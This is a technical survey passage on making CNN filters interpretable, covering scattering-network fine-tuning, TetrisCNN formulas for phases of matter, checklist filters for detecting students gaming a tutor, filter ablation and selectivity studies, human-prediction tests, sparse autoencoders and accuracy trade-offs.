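The wavelet scattering transform, which Stéphane Mallat introduced in 2012, describes an image with wavelets and learns no weights. It applies each wavelet to the image, keeps only the strength of the responses, and averages the strengths over a large area. If it averaged the responses themselves, positive and negative ones would cancel out. For example, responses of 3, −3, 3 and −3 average 0, but their strengths average 3. The result measures how strongly stripes of a certain width and angle appear in the image. The transform can also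 apply a second wavelet to the map of strengths before averaging, to detect larger arrangements such as fine stripes that occur in broad bands.

These averages suit textures, because a repeating pattern makes one picture enough to estimate statistics that other pictures of the same texture share.

### Fine-tuning a scattering network

A network can have the same sequence of steps as a known algorithm and still be hard to interpret, because training may give it weights that have nothing to do with the algorithm. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, call this the algorithmic alignment gap. In their case study on textures, from October 2026, they built a convolutional network whose starting weights carry out the scattering transform exactly. They then fine-tuned it with a penalty on moving away:

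Loss = classification loss + λ × ‖Θ − Θ₀‖²

Θ contains the current weights and Θ₀ the starting weights, so the penalty is λ times the sum of the squared changes. If one weight moves from 0.3 to 0.5 and the others do not change, the penalty is 0.04λ. Doubling that change quadruples the penalty. The researchers compared λ = 0, which removes the penalty, with λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.

They also give a statistical reason for limiting how far the weights may move. Under certain stability conditions, they prove an upper limit on how much worse a network can do on new images than on its training images. This limit is roughly proportional to the distance the weights may move divided by the square root of the number of training images. With a quarter of the images, halving the distance gives about the same guarantee. They use the result to justify the design, not to predict a particular network's accuracy.

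### Checking that the filters are still wavelets

The weights of a wavelet add up to zero, so it doesn't respond to uniform brightness. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues therefore measured each filter's response to uniform brightness, called its zero-frequency component, relative to the filter's size. Filters trained from random weights had large components, and the typical filter was about as bad as the worst. In the fine-tuned scattering network, the typical filter had a much smaller component, and a stronger penalty reduced it further. The worst filter's component grew with the training set, although the penalty limited the growth.

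The researchers note that this test can only rule a filter out. A filter with −1, 0, 1 in every row also adds up to zero, but it isn't a smooth ripple. For positive evidence, they compared the trained filters with Morlet wavelets, which are ripples under a bell-shaped envelope and were the network's starting filters. For each trained filter, they adjusted the angle, frequency, width and proportions of a Morlet wavelet until it matched as closely as possible, then divided the remaining difference by the size of the filter. A value of 0.1 means that the difference is a tenth as large as the filter.

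Filters that had moved less matched better. Fine-tuned filters also matched better than filters that had moved equally far from random starting weights. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning keeps the filters within the family, not just close to their starting points. The comparison supports this only weakly, because the random filters weren't wavelets to begin with. A fairer control would move Morlet wavelets the same distance in random directions and measure how well they still match.

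The transform also needs wavelets of many scales and orientations. The fitted angles, frequencies and widths hardly changed during training with the penalty (λ = 1), but they changed substantially without it on three of the four image collections.

None of these tests covers how the network combines its filters. The original transform applies its wavelets to each channel separately, while fine-tuning lets the network mix channels, so an output may no longer measure one kind of stripe even if every filter is still a wavelet.

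### Accuracy at each penalty strength

The four collections contain textures photographed in everyday settings (DTD), satellite images (EuroSAT), photographs of materials (MinC-2500) and a large set of textures (SuroTex). Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues also tested ScatNet B.A., an earlier design that keeps the wavelets fixed and learns how to combine their outputs. These are the accuracies with all the training images:

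| Network | DTD | EuroSAT | MinC-2500 | SuroTex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, random start | 34.10% | 91.98% | 55.36% | 98.77% |
| Fixed scattering transform | 35.42% | 87.10% | 40.57% | 94.60% |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 0 | 43.25% | 94.45% | 57.19% | 98.87% |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 0.1 | 42.26% | 93.22% | 53.28% | 98.00% |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 1 | 40.80% | 91.98% | 50.03% | 97.63% |
| ScatNet B.A. | 21.93% | 91.95% | 69.61% | 99.47% |

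Starting from wavelets raised accuracy on every collection, though the gain on SuroTex is too small to distinguish from chance. Adding the penalty then lowered accuracy on every collection, by 1.2 to 7.2 points at λ = 1. The setting that best preserves the filters' meaning is therefore the least accurate of the three.

The loss is largest on MinC-2500, which the researchers describe as the least texture-like of the four datasets. Both penalized networks did worse there than the randomly initialized one. ScatNet B.A. did best, more than 12 points ahead of any fine-tuned network, even though its wavelets never change. A network with interpretable filters can therefore still be accurate on these images, but ScatNet B.A. learns in the layers that combine the wavelets, and those layers have no such simple description.

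With few training images, the wavelets improve accuracy much more than the penalty reduces it. When the researchers used 0.5% of the EuroSAT training images, the fine-tuned network reached 64.77% accuracy without the penalty and 62.83% with λ = 1, compared with 45.40% from a random start. On the smallest training set of each collection, λ = 1 never lowered accuracy by more than two points. The researchers did not compare their networks with one pretrained on a large collection of photographs, the usual remedy for a shortage of images.

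### Turning a network into a formula for physical phases

When the data are simple enough, a restricted network can be written as a short formula. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements of atoms arranged in a grid. Each measurement records every atom in one of two states, written as +1 and −1. During the experiment, the atoms change from one kind of order to another, for instance from all being in the same state to a mixture. The network classifies a single measurement as coming from before or after the change.

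TetrisCNN, named for its filters that resemble Tetris blocks, has five parallel branches. Each branch uses one filter shape, which covers a single atom, two neighbours, two diagonal neighbours, three atoms in an L shape or a block of four. Each branch applies its filters at every position, passes the responses through a nonlinear function and averages the results into one number. A small ordinary network then classifies the snapshot from the five numbers.

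The weights in a branch can take any values, but its output always has a readable form. This is because any function of a few values that are all +1 or −1 equals a weighted sum of their products. For two neighbouring atoms a and b, for example:

max(0, a + b) = 0.5 + 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.5ab

Both sides are 2 if both atoms are +1, and 0 otherwise. Ignoring the edges, this branch's average over the whole grid is 0.5, plus the average state of an atom, plus half the average product of two neighbours' states. Physicists call such averages spin correlators. The average product is 1 if neighbours always agree and −1 if they always differ.

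An L1 penalty then removes the branches that are unnecessary for the task. It sums the absolute values of the branches' outputs, each multiplied by a factor that increases with the size of the pattern. The factor is 0.001 for one atom, 0.1 for two, 10 for three and 1,000 for four, so a large pattern is kept only if it improves classification considerably.

In the first experiment, on a grid of 8 by 8 atoms, only the single-atom branch survived. The network's whole rule is to check whether the average state is above 0.387, which means that at least 45 of the 64 atoms are +1. It classified 99.14% of the validation snapshots correctly. In the second experiment, on a grid of 6 by 7, three branches survived and accuracy was 93.54%. Cybiński and colleagues approximated the boundary between the two classes by:

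0.68X² + 0.21X + N − 0.81D + 0.35 = 0

X is the average state of the atoms when the experimenters measure them along one direction. N and D are the average products of the states of neighbours and of diagonal neighbours when they measure along another direction. The formula gives the same answer as the network for 98.30% of snapshots, and a version written in terms of the branch outputs agrees with it for 99.84%. These percentages measure agreement with the network, which is itself sometimes wrong.

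Accuracy hardly changed as the researchers strengthened the penalty. The clearest drop was in the second experiment, where a version with larger filters lost about one point when the penalty suppressed its 4 by 4 branch. Requiring the filters to treat rotated patterns alike also lowered accuracy by about one point in that experiment. But these comparisons are between versions of TetrisCNN, so they measure the accuracy lost by having fewer branches, not by using the design as a whole. The accuracies may also be slightly too high, because the researchers used the validation snapshots to decide when to stop training and had no separate test set.

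In the first experiment, five automatic methods had located a change at about 1.1 microseconds. The readable rule showed that this was when the atoms left their uniform starting state, not the later transition to an alternating pattern, which calculations for similar grids place at about 2.6 to 3.2 microseconds. Without the rule, an accuracy of 99% could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the network had found the later transition.

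Cybiński and colleagues warn that the surviving correlators are useful for the task but not necessarily the most important in physics. Many combinations of branches classify the snapshots about equally well, and the penalty selects a simple one. A surviving branch may therefore have been replaceable by others, like a filter that survives pruning.

### Filters as checklists of student behaviour

*A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors* (Pinto and Paquette, 2025) restricts filters even more tightly. Its network detects students who game a tutoring system, for example by guessing or requesting hints until the program reveals the answer. The data come from 59 students who used an algebra tutor for a school year. An expert had labelled 10,397 short sequences of their actions, 6.8% of them as gaming. Each action has yes-or-no features,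 such as whether the student asked for help or entered an answer similar to the last one.

Each filter covers three consecutive actions and becomes a checklist of the features that must be present, because a penalty of |w² − w| pushes every weight w towards 0 or 1. The penalty is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5, 0.09 for a weight of 0.9, and zero for a weight of 0 or 1. Three more penalties discourage long lists of features for one action, more than one type of action at a time, and combinations that can't occur in the data.

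The last layer then tests for an exact match. It divides each filter's strongest response by the number of features that filter requires and applies a steep threshold just below 1. If a sequence has only three of four required features, the ratio is 0.75 and there is no match. One complete match is enough to flag the sequence. The finished network has no other learned weights, so its list of filters explains every decision.

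Training tended to stall under these constraints, so Pinto and Paquette restarted it at intervals, replacing the worst filters each time. Over 50 rounds of 2,048 filters, they saved the 25,981 filters for which more than 30% of the flagged sequences were gaming. Only 1,359 of these were distinct. Many were redundant because a shorter checklist already matched the same sequences. Removing those left 210 filters, and the final network uses 132 of them.

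Pinto and Paquette suspect that the constraints were too tight, so that training kept arriving at the same filters. The number of duplicates exaggerates this problem, because good filters stayed in the network from one round to the next and could be saved again each time. The table compares the final filters with a set of patterns that researchers had earlier written with an expert's help:

| | Learned filters | Expert patterns |
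|---|---|---|
| Number | 132 | 13 |
| Average features per pattern | 12.0 | 5.1 |
| Precision | 0.324 | 0.307 |
| Recall | 0.422 | 0.528 |
| Kappa | 0.319 | 0.330 |

Precision is the share of flagged sequences that are gaming, and recall is the share of gaming sequences that the model flags. Kappa measures agreement with the expert's labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test set has about 130 gaming sequences, so the difference in recall is about 14 sequences. The longer checklists explain the pattern, because a filter with more requirements raises fewer false alarms but misses more cases.

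None of the 13 expert patterns appeared among the learned filters. A person can read any one of the 132 checklists, but together they contain nearly 1,600 requirements, compared with fewer than 70 in the expert patterns. A network can therefore be hard to explain even when all its rules are accessible. The restriction may also reduce accuracy, because an earlier, less readable model that combined several classifiers reached a kappa of 0.376.

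### Where restrictions cost little

Restricting filters does little harm mainly where the permitted form fits the data. Sound consists of frequencies, textures repeat across an image, and the atoms in the physics experiments have only two states and interact mostly with their neighbours. The restriction then excludes filters that would have been of little use. It can also help when training data are scarce, as the wavelets did on the satellite images.

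Much of the learning can also move to unrestricted parts of the network. SincNet has ordinary layers above its band-pass filters, and TetrisCNN passes its readable numbers to an ordinary classifier. This does little harm in TetrisCNN, because the classifier combines at most three numbers and a short formula can replace it, but SincNet's later layers have no such replacement.

The MinC-2500 results suggest that the advantage weakens as images depart from the assumed structure. TetrisCNN is limited instead by the size of its patterns. A 3 by 3 filter can involve 400 different correlators and a 4 by 4 filter 57,856, so a formula for large patterns would be too long to read. The student network depended on experts who had already decided which features of an action matter.

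Ordinary photographs only partly meet these conditions. The most important first-layer filters in AlexNet already resemble wavelets, so restricting that layer might do little harm. But the hardest filters to interpret are in the later layers, and nobody has a formula with a few adjustable numbers for a pattern like a dog's head.

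## Experiments on selective filters and on human readers

Filter pruning and interpretable training both treat the single filter as the unit to understand. This makes sense only if networks rely on individual filters and people can work out what a filter responds to. Researchers have tested the first assumption by rotating, deleting and retraining filters, and the second by asking people to predict which images activate a filter.

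### Rotating a layer's axes

We can treat the responses of a layer's filters as a point in a space with one axis per filter, but other axes would describe the point equally well. Suppose filter A responds only to wheels and filter B only to fur, so a wheel gives the responses (4, 0) and a patch of fur gives (0, 4). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes these to (2.8, −2.8) and (2.8, 2.8). The wheel and the fur now have the same value on the first axis, so that axis no longer has a single meaning. But the rotation loses no information, because rotating back recovers the original responses.

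Bau and colleagues applied random rotations to the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, then ran Network Dissection on the new axes. The number of different concepts that matched an axis fell by 80%, and by less when the rotation was partial. If most combinations of filters had a clear meaning, the new axes would have matched about as many concepts as the old ones. Training therefore seems to align concepts with individual filters to some extent, which supports interpreting filters one by one.

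Accuracy stays the same because the next layer can undo the rotation before it uses the responses. Bau and colleagues conclude that accuracy neither guarantees interpretability nor requires it. Their experiment doesn't show that a network can learn more interpretable filters without losing accuracy, though, since the rotated network is only a rewritten version of one that had already been trained. Concept whitening also relies on the freedom to rotate the responses, but it chooses the rotation that best matches a set of labelled concepts.

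### Deleting selective filters

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether filters that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured class selectivity with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the filter's average response to the class it responds to most strongly, and μ_rest is its average response to all other classes. If a filter averages 6 on cats, 2 on dogs, 1 on cars and 0 on planes, then μ_rest is 1 and the index is 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71. The index ranges from 0 for a filter that responds equally to every class to 1 for a filter that responds to only one.

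Morcos and colleagues set one filter's responses to zero at a time and recorded how much the network's error increased. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, removing more selective filters tended to increase the error less (a correlation of −0.43). Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and in the later layers there was no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective filters were no more important than unselective ones. They warn that studying highly selective filters may therefore be misleading. However, they tested only selectivity for classes, so their results may not apply to filters that detect a feature shared by several classes, such as wheels.

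Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that an average over all classes hides what selective filters do. They deleted filters from AlexNet and ResNet-18 and measured the damage to each class separately, as in class-wise CAR. One filter in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responds to beds. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Deleting a filter for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. More than half of the filters in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when deleted.

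With 365 classes, the largest drop will often be large by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also deleted random directions, using rotations like those in the Network Dissection experiment. This damaged the worst-affected class less than deleting real filters did, so chance alone doesn't explain the damage from deleting filters.

The two sets of results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that deleting a more selective filter tends to reduce overall accuracy less, but found that it tends to reduce accuracy more on the class most affected. This is partly because overall accuracy is an average over classes. If deleting a filter makes the network fail completely on a class that it previously always recognized, average accuracy over 365 classes falls by only 0.27 points. Deleting a filter that contributes half a point to every class lowers the average more. This explanation is weaker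 for CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the images, but the negative correlation there came mainly from early layers, whose filters tend to detect simple patterns that many classes share.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a filter's label helps to predict its role. They used filters from three copies of AlexNet to train a simple classifier that predicts, from a filter's Network Dissection scores, which of the 365 classes would be harmed most by deleting it. On two other copies, the classifier was right for 39% of the filters, far better than random guessing.

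Researchers usually call such deletion experiments *ablation*, and other ablation experiments have had similarly mixed results. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found some units that matter to most classes, some that matter only to specific classes and some that don't matter at all. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), another study deleted many units together and found that selectivity was mildly beneficial. Redundancy could explain why deleting one unit at a time gives a different result, since near-copies can compensate for the missing unit.

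### Training networks to be more or less selective

Deleting a filter also can't show whether the network needed to learn a selective filter in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by adding the selectivity index to the training objective:

Loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

They averaged the index over the filters in each layer and then over the layers, excluding the output layer. A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α discourages it. They trained 20 networks for each value of α, so small differences in accuracy are more reliable than in most studies of interpretable filters.

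These are the results for networks with reduced selectivity:

| Network | Images | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 → 0.22 | 51.6% → 53.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 → 0.12 | no clear change |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.22 → about 0.09 | no clear change |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.22 → about 0.01 | about 2 points lower |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.35 → about 0.07 | 0.5 points lower |
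| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.35 → about 0.03 | about 1 point lower |

An index of 0.35 means a filter responds about twice as strongly to its preferred class as to the others. At 0.12, the ratio is only about 1.3, and ResNet-18 performed as well as before. Networks therefore learn more class selectivity than they need, and in one case a moderate reduction helped.

Increasing selectivity had the opposite effect. Accuracy fell in all three networks even at α = 0.1, the smallest value Leavitt and Morcos tried. With α = 5, ResNet-18's accuracy was about 25%, less than half its original value. ResNet-20 had lost 5 points by α = 0.7. Rewarding selectivity also silenced some of ResNet-20's filters completely, but changing the network to keep every filter active hardly improved accuracy, so silent filters weren't the main cause of the drop.

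A network could also lower the penalty on selectivity by moving class information from single filters to combinations of them, as in the rotation experiment. Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the rotation with the highest selectivity and found that this maximum also fell as the penalty grew stronger. However, it stayed nearly the same in the last two convolutional layers, which most methods for interpretable filters try to change. In those layers, combinations of filters could still separate the classes even when individual filters could not.

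*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important in the first passes through the training data, which might explain why networks develop more of it than the finished network needs.

### The conflict with class-specific filters

Class-specific gates left the accuracy of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 unchanged. This conflicts with the results of Leavitt and Morcos, who found that even a small reward for selectivity lowered accuracy in the same type of network on the same images.

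One difference is that the gates apply only to the last convolutional layer, whereas the reward applied to all layers before the output. In early layers, the reward could discourage filters for edges and colours that every class needs. But this is at most part of the explanation, because accuracy also fell immediately when Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity in only the last three layers. They did not test the last layer alone.

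The methods also put different amounts of pressure on the filters. The reward applies to the responses the network uses for its answer, and it favours more selectivity however selective the filters already are. The gates act only during part of training, and their sparsity penalty stops applying pressure once they are within their budget. In the finished network, a filter assigned to cats can therefore still respond to dogs and contribute to the answer.

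It's also hard to tell how selective the gated filters became. Liang and colleagues, who developed the gates, reported mutual information rather than the selectivity index, and the two can move in opposite directions. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalization lowered the selectivity index but raised mutual information. A filter that responds to half of the classes can carry a lot of information about the class without strongly favouring any single one.

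The conflict largely disappears with more classes. PICNN, which also assigns filters to classes, lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 by 6.4 points on Tiny ImageNet. This agrees with the harm that Leavitt and Morcos found with the same type of network and the same dataset. Class-specific filters therefore seem to avoid a large loss of accuracy mainly when there are few classes. Even on CIFAR-10, though, a network retrained with gates lost much accuracy in the PICNN experiments.

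The two lines of work have more consistent results on adversarial attacks. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* describes a follow-up in which Leavitt and Morcos found that increasing selectivity made networks more resistant to such attacks, while reducing it made them more resistant to naturally occurring disturbances. Liang and colleagues also found that their gates made attacks less successful.

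### Predicting which images excite a filter

A filter could matter to the network and still be hard for a person to understand. To check their automatic labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images with the regions that most excited a filter and asked whether a phrase described most of them. For filters that people had been able to describe consistently, participants accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written labels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, respectively. But agreeing with a label is easier than using it to predict what the filter will do.

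Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people could predict which images excite a unit, usually a filter. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited the unit and nine that excited it least, then chose which of two new images excited it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. More than 1,900 people on Mechanical Turk gave over 130,000 answers about 767 randomly chosen units, and about 76,000 answers passed the quality checks. Thirty people judged each unit.

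The nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to the much newer ConvNeXt, with 89 million. They also included vision transformers, networks trained on 400 million captioned images and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks. When the examples were real photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers were slightly harder. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet varied from about 60% to 85% and had no clear relationship with how well people did.

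Many researchers also explain a unit with synthetic images, adjusted step by step until they excite the unit strongly. These images helped people less than photographs did in every network where Zimmermann and colleagues tested them.

A score of 80% exaggerates how well people understood the units, because the two new images came from the extremes of each unit's responses. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two networks with slightly less extreme images, from around the 99th percentile. People did much worse, and with synthetic examples they were close to guessing. They did worse still with images from the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units people understood best in the easy test weren't reliably the ones they understood best in the harder tests. These results confirm that a filter's top patches alone are a weak basis for judging it.

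Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how easy a unit is for people to interpret and either how concentrated its responses are in one place in the image or how few images it responds to. They had expected both properties to make units easier to interpret. The result therefore doesn't support the idea that the filter loss makes filters easier to read by training them to have a single peak. It isn't direct evidence against that idea either, because the study included no network with filters trained to be interpretable. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that networks won't become easier to interpret unless researchers explicitly train them for it.

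Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. A later automated version replaced the participants with a measure of how similar two images look. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports that the automated scores correlate with the human results, and that the differences between networks come mainly from a minority of units that are very hard to interpret. An average over all units can therefore obscure this minority.

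*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a related test with 174 participants. They saw synthetic images for a unit, then two copies of one photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the copy that would excite the unit more. Both the network and the method for making the synthetic images affected how often people were right. Participants had to recognize which part of the image mattered, so knowing its general subject wasn't enough. But the units came from the output layer, where each one stands for a class, so the results don't show how well people understand the filters inside a network.

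### Concepts spread over several filters

People may do badly with single filters because the filter is the wrong thing to look at. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has filters by giving each feature its own combination of filters. Suppose a layer with two filters has to represent three patterns:

| Pattern | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
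| Wheels | 1 | 0 |
| Fur | 0 | 1 |
| Text | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Filter 1 responds to wheels and text, and filter 2 responds to fur and text, so both are polysemantic. Still, filter 1 alone indicates wheels, filter 2 alone indicates fur, and both together indicate text. The later layers can distinguish the three patterns as long as wheels and fur rarely appear together, since that would also activate both filters.

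This is consistent with the rotation experiment. Random combinations of filters match fewer concepts than single filters do, but some combinations may match concepts better than any single filter. Zimmermann and colleagues similarly note that people in their study did better than chance, so studying single units isn't entirely misguided, but that this doesn't rule out the network also encoding features in groups of units.

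A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for such combinations. As *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, an encoder turns a layer's responses into a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given image, and a decoder reconstructs the original responses from this list. A common training objective is:

Loss = reconstruction error + λ × sum of the features

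In the example, the responses (0.7, 0.7) could come from a text feature with a strength of 1, or from a wheel feature and a fur feature with a strength of 0.7 each. Both explanations reconstruct the responses exactly, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so the penalty favours the text feature alone.

Researchers first used these autoencoders for interpretation mainly on language models. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends them to vision transformers such as CLIP and DINOv2. It trains an autoencoder on the responses to randomly chosen image patches. A user can then select a patch and find other images that contain the same feature. The aircraft paper applies the technique to an aircraft classifier. It also highlights earlier advice to change a feature and observe the effect, because the images that activate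 a feature most strongly are weak evidence of its meaning on their own.

Sparse autoencoders leave the original network and its accuracy unchanged, which is an advantage over training new filters. But they add a second model that a person has to trust, and its features might not match what the network computes. Researchers are still studying whether sparse autoencoders are as interpretable as they seem, and *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) is one of several recent papers on this question. It cites a work on whether the autoencoders do better than random baselines.

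### Scoring filters with SemanticLens

Other researchers are trying to measure how clear filters are without human judges or a fixed list of labels. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) describe each unit with a vector from a separate model such as CLIP, which learned from images and their captions. They collect the images that activate the unit most, crop them to the relevant part, convert each crop into a vector with CLIP and average the vectors. On ImageNet, about 30 images per unit were enough for a stable average.

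The similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), it is 0.8, while identical vectors have a similarity of 1. Since CLIP can also turn text into a vector, a person can type "wheel" and find the units whose vectors are closest to the word's vector. Unlike Network Dissection, this method doesn't require labelled pixels.

Dreyer and colleagues also score each network for clarity, polysemanticity (units that encode several concepts) and redundancy, and use the scores to compare designs and training procedures. Separate scores are useful because a filter's average vector can mislead. If a filter responds to both cats and cars, its vector would fall between the two and might resemble neither. A layer's filters could also all be clear but detect the same thing. The scores still depend on how CLIP measures similarity, which may work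 less well for specialized images.

Training techniques meant for other purposes can change these properties. Zhou and colleagues tested dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network doesn't depend too much on any of them. When they switched off half of the filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer at each step, deleting a single filter from the finished network did much less damage to any one class. Far fewer filters matched a concept in Network Dissection, and accuracy was 2% lower. Dropout therefore spread information about the classes over more filters but made individual filters less meaningful. In the layer below, single filters became more important to particular classes, which partly compensated for the change.

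### Whether interpretability has to cost accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, one of the developers of concept whitening, argues that a model doesn't have to be less accurate for people to understand it. The rotation experiment supports the basic idea, because two networks that give identical answers can differ greatly in how many of their filters have a clear meaning. Concept whitening changed accuracy by less than one point in its developers' main tests.

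There are still reasons to expect that making filters interpretable will lower accuracy or require a larger network. If a layer represents more features than it has filters, each filter can have a single meaning only if the layer loses some features or gains filters. Any extra training goal can also move the weights away from the values that classify best, as the reward for class selectivity did.

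*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives a more precise reason why concept bottleneck models lose accuracy. If the named concepts leave out something relevant, the model can't use it. For example, a network whose only concepts are "whiskers" and "tail" can't reliably tell a cat from a tiger. Many newer models therefore add a side channel, which passes unnamed information directly to the final step. This recovers most of the lost accuracy, but a person can no longer explain every answer using the concepts alone.

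To measure how much a model relies on the side channel, Debot and Marra replaced the channel's content with values that don't depend on the image and counted how often the answer stayed the same. If it stays the same for 600 of 1,000 images, the score is 0.6. They found that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel. Adding a penalty for differences between the answers with and without the replacement made the models rely on it less.

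Even a complete set of concepts may not be enough if the final step must be simple. Suppose an image belongs to a class when it shows exactly one of two concepts. The concepts determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them can separate the class from the rest. A model with a readable linear final step would have to get the answer from the side channel. Replacing that step with a neural network would let the model use the concepts but make it harder to follow.

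Most axes in concept whitening have no assigned concept, so they can act as a side channel too. Accuracy may therefore have changed little because much of the layer remained free to carry other information. One could apply Debot and Marra's test here by replacing the values on the unlabelled axes and counting how many answers change.
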